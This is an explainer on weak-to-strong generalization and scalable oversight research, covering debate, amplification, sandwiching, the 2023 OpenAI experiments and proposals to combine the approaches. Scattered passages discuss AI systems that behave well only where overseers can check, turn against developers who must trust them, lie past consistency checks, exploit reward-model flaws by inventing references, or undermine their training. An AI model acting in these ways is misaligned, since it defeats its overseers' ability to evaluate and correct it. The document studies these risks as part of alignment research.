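# Weak-to-strong generalization and its influence on scalable oversight research

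## Background: how to supervise a model stronger than its overseer

Weak-to-strong generalization is the tendency of a strong AI model to outperform a weaker one after learning a task from the weaker one's labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the term in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* in December 2023. They meant their experiments as a stand-in for the problem of how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, which nobody could yet study directly. Other researchers had worked on that problem for years under the name "scalable oversight", mostly by looking for ways to improve the overseer's judgment.

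A standard method for training chat models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a separate reward model learns to predict their ratings, and further training pushes the first model toward outputs with high predicted ratings. Nothing in this process checks the ratings. The method therefore assumes that raters recognize good performance when they see it, which Dung and Mai (2025) count among its strong assumptions in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*.

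Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. A rater who runs the program and reads a small part of it can reject a program that crashes, but can't tell whether the code follows the user's intentions throughout, whether the model answers questions about the code honestly, or whether the code is safe to run. Suppose two versions differ only by a flaw in a file that the rater never opens. Both get the same rating, so training doesn't favor the sound one. If the flaw makes the program look better in a quick trial, the flawed version gets the higher rating and training reinforces it.

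In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike describes the problem with two lines on a graph. One line shows the difficulty of tasks that models can take on, which rises as AI advances. The other shows the hardest task that an unaided person can reliably evaluate, which stays about the same. Leike expects RLHF to start failing where the lines meet.

### Better overseers, or models that generalize

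One response is to strengthen the overseer, usually with help from other models. For example, a second model could report possible bugs to the rater of the million-line program, giving the line at fault and an input that triggers each bug. Confirming such a report takes far less work than finding the bug, as Leike points out, so the rater can judge the program better without becoming a better programmer. But the second model may miss bugs, and on harder tasks the rater may have no good way to know when to trust it.

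The other response accepts that the rater will make mistakes and relies on the trained model to generalize past them. Burns and colleagues reason that a model able to write complicated code should already have, from its original training, some representation of whether code does what a user asked for. The labels then only have to bring out that knowledge, and imperfect labels might be enough. The risk is that the model learns to reproduce the rater's errors, since doing so fits the labels better than answering correctly. Whether this happens is an empirical question. In the 2023 experiments, the strong models usually beat their weak supervisors but fell short of what they achieved with correct labels.

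Neither response was new by then. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), which announced a team for aligning systems much smarter than people, had included both, calling them "scalable oversight" and "generalization". Two years earlier, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had proposed an experiment on generalization in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021). Researchers would train a model to answer honestly where people can check the answers, then test whether it stays honest where they can't. A commenter on that post called the hopeful view "optimism about generalization" and was generally skeptical of it.

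### The proposals of 2018 to 2021

Debate was the earliest of the well-known schemes for strengthening the overseer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described a zero-sum game between two AI agents, judged by a human. Each agent sees a question and states an answer, the agents take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. If the question is where to go on vacation, one agent might propose Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to assess the point where the dispute ends, rather than everything relevant to the choice. The scheme depends on the central claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

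Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to show how much a limited judge might be able to decide. Let $H$ be a judge limited to fast (polynomial-time) computations. Alone, $H$ can answer questions in the class P. If an agent supplies an answer $x$ for $H$ to check, $H$ can also answer questions in NP, the class whose answers are quick to verify. If a second agent tries to rebut the first, $H$ can decide whether some $x$ survives every rebuttal $y$, written $\exists x\,\forall y\,H(q,x,y)$ for a question $q$. Each further turn adds another quantifier. With polynomially many turns and perfect play, debate covers PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can decide with a polynomial amount of memory. Irving and colleagues present this only as an analogy. Real agents don't play perfectly, and people tend to judge arguments by what they already believe.

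Amplification strengthens the overseer by splitting up the work. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) starts with a human expert $H$ and a model $X$ that at first answers at random. The expert breaks a question into subquestions, gives them to copies of $X$, and combines the answers. $X$ is then trained to predict the answers of this composite system, $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$, and the cycle repeats with a better $X$. $X$ has more to learn as long as the expert with several copies of $X$ does somewhat better than $X$ alone. For example, to compare two designs for a city's transit system, the expert could have copies of $X$ estimate the costs, likely ridership and risks, then decide how much each should count.

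Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, with a hard-coded algorithm in place of the expert. $X$ learned almost as fast as a model trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the algorithm per task, while ordinary training took tens of millions of examples. They acknowledge that the experiments give no evidence about whether people can break up interesting real tasks in this way, which the whole approach assumes.

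A month later, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), most of them at the AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed recursive reward modeling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They regard it as an instance of amplification. A user trains a first agent, $A_1$, on tasks simple enough to judge unaided. $A_1$ then helps the user evaluate a second agent, $A_2$, on a harder task, $A_2$ helps with $A_3$, and so on. One of their examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take the user far too long, so an assistant summarizes the plot, checks the grammar and traces how the characters develop, all of which is easier than writing the book. The scheme needs evaluation to be easier than production at each step. It also needs a complete list of things to evaluate, because the new agent may optimize any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. Leike and colleagues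 leave open whether errors accumulate, with small mistakes in $A_1$'s help causing larger ones in the training of $A_2$. In the talk on hard tasks, Leike adds that a model that can tell which tasks its overseers are able to evaluate might behave well only on those.

Whether such a scheme has worked is hard to test. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a 2024 review of open problems, treats this difficulty as a matter of definition, since the tasks that call for scalable oversight are those on which people struggle to evaluate performance. Sandwiching is a way around this. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed it in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Cotra started from GPT-3, a language model that seemed to have learned enough medicine to give better health advice than strangers on Facebook, but by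 default imitated a random internet user.

The proposal was to pick a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than another, then find ways to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgments. People who can't program might try to train a coding model as well as software engineers could, or people who speak only English might supervise translation from French. Cotra expected the less capable group to need assistant models, a division of the problem among many people, and simpler explanations from the model itself, so debate and amplification are natural methods to try in a sandwiching test. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first such study and states the test's essential rule, that the experts contribute nothing until they grade the result at the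 end.

### Telling influence from resemblance

In all of these proposals, a weaker party oversees a stronger one, as in the experiments of Burns and colleagues. This similarity makes it easy to credit the 2023 paper with too much influence. Its influence depends on how a later study or plan uses the result, and there are five uses to distinguish.

The slightest form of influence is a citation for context. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on scalable oversight, mentions weak-to-strong generalization in one sentence of its related work, next to recursive reward modeling. A later study may instead share the design, in which a weaker model or person trains or judges a stronger model while the experimenters hold the correct answers. It may use performance gap recovered (PGR), the measure that Burns and colleagues defined. PGR is based on the gap in performance between the weak supervisor and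 a strong model trained on correct labels, and it gives the share of that gap that the weakly supervised strong model closes. A study may also use the training method and finetune a strong model on a weak supervisor's labels. Or the result may change a plan or a conclusion. For example, a laboratory might shift its priorities, or researchers might reach a verdict on an oversight method that they would not have reached otherwise.

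Researchers sometimes cite a paper without knowing much about it. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) credits Burns and colleagues with showing that a weak AI can make a strong one less harmful, but they measured accuracy on language benchmarks, on chess puzzles and in predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

A shared design is also poor evidence of influence because it is older than the weak-to-strong paper. In 2018, Irving and colleagues wanted to test debate with agents more capable than the judge, but hardly any such agents existed. They instead gave the agents information that the judge lacked, as a substitute for greater ability. Their judge was an image classifier that received six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Then two agents with access to the whole image, one honest and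 one lying, took turns choosing the pixels. The honest agent won on 88.9% of the images when the liar had to commit to a false label in advance, and on 74.4% when it did not.

Researchers used the approach again just before OpenAI's paper came out. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (November 2023), the judges had only limited access to the text under debate. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023) cites as its basis the 2018 debate proposal and a newer agenda from New York University and Anthropic. Burns and colleagues note that their own setup resembles sandwiching. A 2024 experiment in which a small model judges a debate between larger ones could therefore be based on the 2018 work without drawing on theirs. Researchers also brought ideas from the earlier work into the later work. Leike helped write the recursive reward modeling proposal, co-led OpenAI's Superalignment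 team and is an author of OpenAI's 2023 paper.

The training method and the measure are better evidence of influence, but the method must be identified carefully. Training a student model on a teacher's labels is an old technique, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge, and their work differed in using a student much more capable than its teacher. A study that reports PGR by name has almost certainly drawn on their paper, but its researchers could have reached the same conclusion with another measure. Showing that a research plan changed requires comparing it with an earlier one. OpenAI's plan of July 2023 already included generalization, so finding it in a later plan proves little unless the planners also say that the experiments made them raise or lower its priority.

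## The 2023 weak-to-strong experiments

Burns and colleagues replaced the human overseer with a small language model. When a person supervises a superhuman system, nobody knows how well the system would have done with correct labels. On a task with known answers, experimenters can train a stronger model on either the small model's labels or the correct ones and compare the results.

The models all came from one series and shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data. GPT-4 was the largest, and pretraining it took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. All were base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't been trained to follow instructions. The series didn't include GPT-2 or GPT-3, so a "GPT-2-level" supervisor in these experiments is a small model comparable to GPT-2.

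### The design and the measure

Each experiment had three steps. The researchers first finetuned a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels for a task and had it label examples it hadn't trained on. They then finetuned a larger model, the strong student, on those weak labels. Finally, they finetuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels and used its performance, the strong ceiling, as the measure of the larger model's full ability on the task.

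For the language tasks, the researchers split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half, and used its predictions on the other half to train the student. They kept questions that shared a premise in the same half, so the supervisor never labeled a question closely related to one in its training data. The weak labels were probabilities. If the supervisor gave a proposed answer a 70% chance of being right, the student was trained to predict 70%.

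The student never trained on ground-truth labels, but the researchers repeatedly checked students against those labels while developing their methods. This risks producing methods that suit only the tasks used in development. As a precaution, they left GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of development.

To compare results across tasks, they defined performance gap recovered:

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{weak-to-strong performance}-\text{weak performance}}{\text{strong ceiling performance}-\text{weak performance}}$$

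A PGR of 1 means the weak labels work as well as correct ones. At 0, the student performs as well as its supervisor, and below 0 it performs worse.

A small side experiment on image classification gives a worked example. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which named 56.6% of the test images correctly. The students used DINO models, which had learned from images without any labels. Burns and colleagues kept each DINO model fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top of it. With AlexNet's labels, a student based on one DINO model reached 60.7%, and with correct labels it reached 63.7%. Its PGR was therefore

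$$\frac{60.7-56.6}{63.7-56.6}=\frac{4.1}{7.1}\approx 0.58.$$

A student based on a better DINO model reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct ones, for a PGR of $7.6/18.3\approx 0.42$. This student was more accurate than the one based on the weaker model but had a lower PGR, because the weak labels left more of its ability unused. So a developer can't use PGR to choose which of two students to deploy. PGR is also unreliable when the supervisor is about as good as the ceiling, because the denominator is then close to zero. When the research group EleutherAI later repeated the experiment with open models, it had to set aside four of its 25 datasets because the supervisor, the student and the ceiling all scored almost perfectly on them.

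*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes these three steps and this ratio as a pipeline that later work has adopted.

### Results on three kinds of task

The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense, sentiment, and whether one statement follows from another. Burns and colleagues turned all of them into yes-or-no questions. For example, they split a multiple-choice science question into several items, each with one candidate answer that the model had to classify as right or wrong. They balanced the data so that guessing would give 50% accuracy.

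Students beat their supervisors in almost every pairing. PGR was above 20% even when the student had many orders of magnitude more compute than the supervisor. It rose with supervisor size and with student size, and was often above 50% for the largest students. The paper reports in summary that GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap under a GPT-2-level supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR over the 22 datasets was only about 25%.

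Some of this ability may have been easy to recover. On seven of the language tasks, the researchers also tested models without finetuning, giving them five correctly labeled examples in the prompt. Small models did poorly, but on many tasks the largest ones came close to what finetuning on correct labels achieved, so they evidently needed little help to apply what they knew. Burns and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data already contained many of these tasks in some form, which would make the students' success less impressive.

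The chess experiments used puzzles from the website Lichess, each a position with one best move. The model received the moves that led to the position and had to produce the next one. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the gap between supervisor and student was small. For any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, the reverse of the pattern on language tasks.

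Some of the strong chess students also did worse than the same base model before any finetuning. The pretraining data included many games between good players, and labels from a much weaker supervisor could undo part of what the model had learned from those games. PGR doesn't measure this loss. It compares the student with its supervisor, so a student that loses half its skill but stays ahead of the supervisor still gets a positive score.

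The third task was reward modeling, with the data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's own reward models. Each item consists of a conversation $d$ and two possible replies, $c_1$ and $c_2$, and the label records which reply a human rater preferred. The reward model $M$ gives each reply a score. Its estimate of the probability that the rater preferred $c_2$ is

$$\sigma\big(M(d,c_2)-M(d,c_1)\big),$$

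where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. A small reward model produced these probabilities as weak labels, and a larger one learned from them.

In reward modeling, the students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in compute. This is the least encouraging result in the paper, and reward modeling is the only one of the three tasks that is part of ordinary alignment training. Burns and colleagues concluded in 2023 that simple RLHF "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models without additional work. They changed this to "may scale poorly" in the version published at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. Both versions list as an open question why reward modeling went so much worse than the language tasks.

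Copying the supervisor may not always be a failure. It clearly was in the reward modeling experiment, because the weak label was a small model's guess at what a person preferred, and a student that copies the guess misses the preference. If people supervise a superhuman model, their own ratings replace the weak labels. Copying those ratings is a mistake only where the raters would have judged differently had they understood what they were rating. This applies to a program too long for anyone to read, but less clearly to matters of taste, where there may be nothing more correct than the rating.

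The students did copy their supervisors to some extent. With unlimited data, a student that fitted its labels perfectly would reproduce the supervisor's errors and PGR would be zero, so any success depends on imperfect imitation. In reward modeling, when the gap between student and supervisor was wide, the student's accuracy rose, then began to fall well before it had gone through the data once. Compared with training to the end, stopping at the best moment would have added about 5 percentage points to PGR in reward modeling and about 15 on the language tasks. But finding that moment requires correct answers, which a real overseer wouldn't have.

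Larger students copied the supervisor's errors less than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. This helped the method, but Burns and colleagues warn that it may not hold for human supervisors, whose errors may be much easier for a future model to predict.

### Methods for recovering more of the gap

The method with the largest effect was an auxiliary confidence loss, an extra term in the training objective that reinforces the student's own predictions, including those that contradict the weak label. Burns and colleagues write the whole objective as

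$$L(f)=\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\,(1-\alpha)\,f_w(x)+\alpha\,\hat f_t(x)\big).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the student's probability that the answer to item $x$ is yes, and $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's. $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's prediction rounded to 1 if it is above a threshold $t$ and to 0 otherwise. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much this rounded prediction counts. Cross-entropy (CE) penalizes the distance between the prediction and the target.

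Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being right, the student gives it 90%, and $\alpha$ is 0.75. The student's prediction rounds to 1, so the target is $0.25\times 0.3+0.75\times 1=0.825$. This keeps the student near its original prediction, whereas ordinary finetuning would pull it down toward 0.3. The supervisor's predictions have more weight early in training, because $\alpha$ starts at zero and rises to its maximum over the first fifth of the run. The maximum was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

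On the language tasks, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% when the gap between supervisor and student was widest. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-4 trained this way under a GPT-2-level supervisor typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

The confidence loss made small students slightly worse, and it did little good, or some harm, when supervisor and student were close in ability. This is probably because the method reinforces confident errors as readily as confident correct answers, so it needs a student whose initial predictions are mostly right. The researchers also set the threshold so that half of the predictions in each batch rounded to 1, which matched their balanced data. A real overseer might not know how the data is balanced. They say this balancing is practical only for classification with few categories, though in most cases it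 made little difference. The confidence loss also didn't work on the ChatGPT preference data, where students had recovered the least.

The EleutherAI replication supports the basic effect better than it supports the confidence loss. A Qwen1.5 model with half a billion parameters supervised a Llama 3 model with eight billion, and the student beat the supervisor on all 21 usable datasets. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21, but a significance test on the average improvement gave $p=0.135$, so chance could account for it. This is consistent with the 2023 result, because EleutherAI estimates that its two models correspond to sizes at which the confidence loss also made little difference in OpenAI's experiments.

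For chess, Burns and colleagues tried bootstrapping, an older idea in alignment research. A small model $M_1$ labels data for a slightly larger model $M_2$, then $M_2$ labels new data for $M_3$, and so on up to the largest. They used two intermediate sizes and a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles at each step. PGR improved, most of all for the larger students, whose accuracy had leveled off when a very weak supervisor trained them directly. Bootstrapping probably helped because PGR in chess was high when supervisor and student were close in size and low when they were far apart, so several short steps lost less than one long step. On the language tasks and in reward modeling, PGR didn't fall as the gap widened. Accordingly, bootstrapping gave only small improvements on language tasks and none in reward modeling in preliminary tests.

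An additional round of training before the student saw any weak labels improved results in reward modeling. The researchers finetuned the student to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, with good and bad replies mixed together and the human preferences removed. They reasoned that a base model may already know a good deal about what makes a reply helpful, and that training on relevant text would make this knowledge more readily available. This generative finetuning raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, measured against a ceiling model that had received the same additional training.

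Combined with stopping training at the best point, it brought PGR to 30–40%, close to the results on the other tasks. That figure overstates what an overseer could achieve, because the stopping point was chosen using correct answers that an overseer wouldn't have. The text may also have helped the students indirectly, since people or stronger models had written some of the replies.

Burns and colleagues also tried several standard ways of keeping a model from fitting its training data too closely, such as dropout and weight decay, as well as training objectives designed for noisy labels, averaging of model weights, and rephrased versions of the questions. None gave a significant improvement. Discarding all but the supervisor's most confident labels helped only when the labels were very poor, around 60% accurate, not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. The researchers didn't tune these methods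 carefully, so the failures are weak evidence against them.

Another experiment suggests that the students had learned more than their answers showed. Burns and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the correct answer from a model's internal activations. The probe was right 72% of the time on average on the untouched base model and 78% after the model had been finetuned on weak labels, so weak supervision had made the correct answer easier to find inside the model. The 78% was noticeably better than the finetuned model's own answers and not far from the 82% of a model finetuned on correct labels. However, training the probe still required correct labels, so the problem of obtaining them remained.

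Later work has achieved much higher numbers than these, though with other models and data. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two people spent a week tuning four earlier methods on a pair of small open models and reached a PGR of 0.23. AI agents then reached 0.97 on the same pair, but their best method gave no statistically significant improvement on the production model Claude Sonnet 4.

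### How the experiments relate to scalable oversight

Burns and colleagues describe their work as studying generalization rather than improving supervision. They note that oversight methods typically exploit a feature of the problem, for example that people can split it into parts. Weak-to-strong training relies instead on what the student model has already learned.

The paper calls weak-to-strong generalization and scalable oversight complementary, since oversight methods have the weak supervisor interact with the strong model to produce better labels, and better labels help any student. It doesn't test the two together. All of its supervisors label the data once, without help from the student or any other model.

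The December 2023 version also claims that the setup "can be used to compare scalable oversight methods, generalization-based methods, and more". It gives no procedure, but researchers could keep the same supervisor, student and ceiling across three conditions. The supervisor would label the data alone in the first, read a debate or a critique before labeling in the second, and label alone in the third while the student trained with the confidence loss. PGR would then measure the gains from better oversight and better training on the same scale. Burns and colleagues ran no such comparison, and they left the sentence out of the 2024 version without giving a reason.

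Both versions compare the setup to sandwiching. The weak supervisor corresponds to the non-experts in a sandwiching test, and the correct labels correspond to the experts who grade the outcome. Unlike the non-experts, who may question the model and use its help, the weak supervisor never sees what the student produces. The experiment also involves no people, which Burns and colleagues count as an advantage because researchers can run it quickly, on any task and with any pair of models. But this leaves open whether people would make the kinds of errors that small models make, and the authors suggest checking this by having people supervise strong models on subjects outside their expertise.

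EleutherAI's results, like OpenAI's, varied a great deal from one dataset to the next. EleutherAI argues that an overseer who relied on generalization would therefore have to check, task by task, whether the model had generalized as intended. That check needs a signal more reliable than ordinary human judgment, which scalable oversight is meant to supply. EleutherAI concludes that weak-to-strong generalization is not a complete solution to the problem by itself. On this argument, success with weak labels would reduce the need for oversight methods in training, but they would still be needed to check the result.

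### The reinforcement learning step

Burns and colleagues' largest omission was the last stage of RLHF, in which developers optimize the chat model, or policy, against the reward model. They stated that their goal was an accurate reward model.

A reward model can be accurate and still fail once a policy is trained against it. Accuracy measures how often the reward model ranks two existing replies the same way a person did. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes new replies, and training favors those that score highest, even when the scores are wrong. For example, a reward model might rank 95% of test pairs correctly but overrate replies with invented references. If few test replies contain invented references, the flaw barely affects accuracy. But the policy can raise its score by inventing references, and over many rounds of training it will tend to do so.

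The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) calls this reward overoptimization and describes how Gao and colleagues measured it in 2023. They optimized a policy against one reward model and also scored its replies with a second, held-out reference model. The difference between the two scores indicates how far the policy has exploited quirks of the first model instead of improving. Too much optimization makes the replies worse by the standard the reward model was meant to represent.

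Weak labels could make this problem worse. A weak supervisor's errors tend to follow patterns, and a student that learns such a pattern becomes a reward model with a consistent flaw, which a policy can exploit more easily than scattered mistakes. The 2023 experiments can't show whether this happens in practice. Burns and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether a reward model with a high PGR would hold up under reinforcement learning.

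Later studies have come closer to testing the finished model. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024), OPT-125M, a 125-million-parameter language model, supplied the preference judgments for aligning models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. The results matched or surpassed those from human feedback, and they improved with the size of the student. For the 1.3-billion-parameter student, feedback from larger supervisors was hardly better than feedback from the weak one. These findings are more encouraging than the 10% of the performance gap recovered in OpenAI's reward modeling task, but the two are hard to compare because the 2024 study evaluated the finished models' replies, partly using GPT-4, and its largest student was small by the standards of the time.

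*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) applies PGR to training against a reward. In one task, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, learns to write plans for alignment experiments. The ceiling is a model trained directly on an expert model's scores, and the baseline is a model trained on a weaker proxy's scores. The methods under test give the proxy the expert's written comments so that it grades better, and the study reports how much of the gap they recover and how many expert judgments they need. In the 2023 experiments, the lower reference point was the weak supervisor's own performance rather than that of a model trained under weak supervision. The supervision also stayed fixed in 2023, whereas this study closes the gap by improving the supervision, which makes its method closer to scalable oversight.

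## Proposals to combine the two approaches, and the dispute over terms

The 2023 experiments tested generalization alone, using labels that no oversight method had improved, but Burns and colleagues didn't expect developers to rely only on generalization. In Appendix G of their paper, they adopt the plan of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which aims first for a model that can do alignment research. Developers would align this model with whatever techniques scale best, then test it, for instance by trying to provoke bad behavior and by examining its internal workings. Finally, they would use a large amount of computing power to have it work out how to align far more capable systems. Weak-to-strong training is one candidate for aligning the first model, alongside RLHF, scalable oversight and others. They argue that RLHF is unlikely to be enough because the model will probably surpass people in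 important ways.

The training would try to bring out a judgment the model can already make, such as whether an action endangers people, a statement is true, a behavior follows the user's instruction, or code has a security hole. Ideally this judgment would be robust enough to serve as a reward model for training other systems. If it were much less robust, researchers might only be able to query it by hand as an "oracle", which could still help them find a more robust solution.

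The appendix lists six assumptions behind this plan:

- Base models will be highly intelligent but won't have long-term goals, so they won't deceive their trainers from the start.
- The judgment that training brings out will hold up under optimization, or alignment will need only a little optimization.
- The model will have a concept, such as honesty, that extends to hard cases as people would want if they understood all that the model does, and that is natural enough to the model for training to bring it out.
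- Progress will be gradual enough for somewhat superhuman models to finish the alignment work before much more powerful ones exist.
- The first models able to automate alignment research will be only moderately superhuman.
- Developers won't have to settle philosophical questions about human values first.

Burns and colleagues treat these as assumptions that researchers should test. Their own experiments mainly test whether weak labels can bring out a concept, and the results varied by task. They were worst for reward modeling, although the plan would benefit most from a reward model.

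### Leike's combinations

In December 2023, Jan Leike's post *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* described how the two approaches might work together. Either could solve the problem alone if it worked perfectly, but Leike expected to need both and thought the best mixture would depend on engineering details.

With recursive reward modeling, people would use an AI assistant to help them compare a model's answers. Developers would then use a weak-to-strong method to train their most powerful model on these comparisons, and use the resulting reward model to train agents. The assistant would make the comparisons more accurate, and the weak-to-strong method is meant to keep the reward model from learning the errors that remain.

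With debate, people would judge a set of debates, and developers would train their most powerful model to generalize those verdicts to new debates, instead of training the debaters directly on them. With task decomposition, a model would repeatedly split a task until the pieces couldn't be divided further, and a reward model trained on human preferences by a weak-to-strong method would supervise the pieces. Developers could also apply scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization, in either order, to the model that does the work.

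Developers could also divide the tasks, using scalable oversight wherever it works and relying on generalization elsewhere, for example where evaluating an answer is no easier than producing it, where labeled data is very scarce, or where deployment data differs from training data.

Later evidence gives some reason for caution about unfamiliar data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a supervisor on ordinary images and had it label corrupted ones. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 types of corruption. They got better results by using several supervisors and letting the student learn how much weight to give each. The result doesn't apply directly to the change Leike had in mind, which occurs between the model's training and its deployment. In this experiment, the data changed between the supervisor's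 training and its labeling.

Most of the combinations need a strong reward model trained on weak labels. A November 2025 forum post, also titled *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, points out that poor results in reward modeling limit the method's usefulness in any such combination. Its author contacted one of the OpenAI researchers, who had not been working on the method because it sometimes fails. Leike acknowledges that OpenAI had not yet studied how well such a reward model would withstand optimization.

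### The leap of faith, and validation as a way around it

Developers who rely on generalization for tasks that nobody can evaluate take what Leike calls a "leap of faith", and he is "not a fan" of doing so. They may know how well the method works on other tasks, and they may be able to check a few answers at great expense, but they have to trust the model on the rest. A superhuman model would probably recognize when developers have to trust it, which makes this a natural point for it to turn against them.

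Developers could also combine the two approaches by using one to check a model trained with the other. They could train a model with scalable oversight, then evaluate it with a reward model trained on human labels by a weak-to-strong method. If the reward model's scores conflict with the judgments reached through scalable oversight, people know where to look more closely, and they don't have to assume that the reward model is right. Developers could also do the reverse, training a model against a weak-to-strong reward model and then having people use the trained model as an assistant to look for faults in its own behavior.

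Leike regards this as one of many consistency checks. A model's claims should agree with those of a copy finetuned on human labels, with the model's own answers when the question is reworded, with its critiques and explanations, and with what researchers find in its internal workings. A lying model would have to pass every check, and each new check raises the level of ability it needs. Developers would need enough checks that even their best models could not pass them all while lying. The argument is weaker if several checks can fail for the same reason, because a model that gets past one of them then gets past the others with little extra effort.

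### Four orders of magnitude

Appendix G puts the gap that the plan must bridge at perhaps four orders of magnitude of effective compute, which counts improvements in training methods as well as the amount of computation. The target is therefore a model with up to 10,000 times the effective pretraining compute of a human-level one. Leike explains how the available methods might cover this gap. On the same scale, superintelligence is more than ten orders of magnitude above human level, and the plan leaves that problem to the automated researchers.

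Leike assigns one order of magnitude to weak-to-strong training without any special methods. He expects another one or two to come from people's ability to evaluate work they couldn't produce. This leaves one or two for scalable oversight or other techniques. OpenAI's experiments with InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, provide some evidence for the second estimate. The difference between what hired workers could write and what they could evaluate corresponded to roughly two to three orders of magnitude of pretraining compute.

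The 2023 experiments compared models whose sizes spanned about seven orders of magnitude. The students usually recovered only part of the difference, so this range doesn't mean that weak labels bridged a gap that large. Leike allows for a gap of only one order of magnitude.

The sum is less reliable than the individual figures because it assumes that the gains are separate. Burns and colleagues note that scalable oversight methods often exploit the fact that evaluation is easier than generation, so some of the gain from easier evaluation may be the same gain that Leike hopes to get from scalable oversight.

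Leike calls the total a rough educated guess and says compute is an imperfect proxy for ability. Models also have different strengths from people. GPT-4 would beat anyone at a trivia quiz but lose to most educated people at arithmetic. A model that outperforms human alignment researchers at every relevant task will probably be far ahead of them at many, so it might be more than four orders of magnitude above human level.

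### One research direction

Ansh Radhakrishnan, with help from colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, made a stronger proposal the same month in *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Radhakrishnan argues that researchers should treat the two approaches as a single research direction, combine them freely, and compare any new method of one kind with methods of the other kind and with hybrids.

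Sandwiching would provide a common test for the two approaches. Researchers would withhold the correct answers in some domain and try to get the best possible performance by any means. A weaker language model could replace the human overseer. It could train on some correct labels to reach roughly human competence at the task, but no other model could train on any. This is close to the comparison that Burns and colleagues mentioned without giving a procedure. Radhakrishnan is unsure how anyone could become confident that weak-to-strong techniques work on models that deliberately undermine their training.

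The post describes two hybrid protocols. In one, a person compares two responses from a model and may ask the model to criticize both. The person then picks the better response and states how confident they are. A reward model trains either on the confident choices alone or on all of them, with an extra loss term that encourages confident predictions.

The other proposal adapts amplification. A human $H$ assisted by copies of a language model $W$ forms a system written $\mathrm{Amp}(H,W)$. A stronger model $S$ learns to imitate this system from labels with random noise added. The noise is meant to make the system harder to copy exactly, so that $S$ learns something more robust than a simulation of $H$ and $W$.

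The 2023 results give only limited support to the weak-to-strong half of either protocol. When Burns and colleagues added random noise to weak labels, the students copied their supervisors less closely, especially early in training, but ended up no more accurate. Keeping only the most confident labels helped only when the labels were very poor, and the confidence loss didn't work on preference data. Critiques might change this by making a rater's confidence more informative, which is a reason to test the hybrid as a whole.

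Radhakrishnan also gives a practical reason for studying the approaches separately for now. Generalization is most interesting to study when the gap between supervisor and student is large, and OpenAI's weakest supervisors were far below GPT-4. But a GPT-2-level model can't follow basic instructions, so it can't question a debater, use a critique or break up a task. In 2023 even the best models were barely good enough for such protocols, so a much weaker model could hardly serve as the overseer. Radhakrishnan expected this to change as models improved, and thought it important to unify the approaches by the time models become dangerous enough to threaten humanity.

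This obstacle has since shrunk. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model criticizes a strong model's work instead of labeling or judging it. The critiques improved the strong model both when it received them without further training and when they were used to train it. The paper describes weak-to-strong generalization and scalable oversight as related research directions and presents its method as a contribution to both.

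Radhakrishnan also suggests that developers could train a model under strong supervision in a hard but well-understood field and hope that it generalizes to alignment research. The tasks that people can evaluate aren't always easier than those they can't. Designing secure cryptography, for example, may be as hard as alignment research, and people may judge it better only because they have worked on it for longer. Radhakrishnan thinks that generalizing from such a field is probably easier than the usual goal of generalizing from easy tasks to hard ones, though developers will eventually need both. Developers could also use these fields to run sandwiching tests on the same models they plan to deploy.

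### A technique, or a model of the problem

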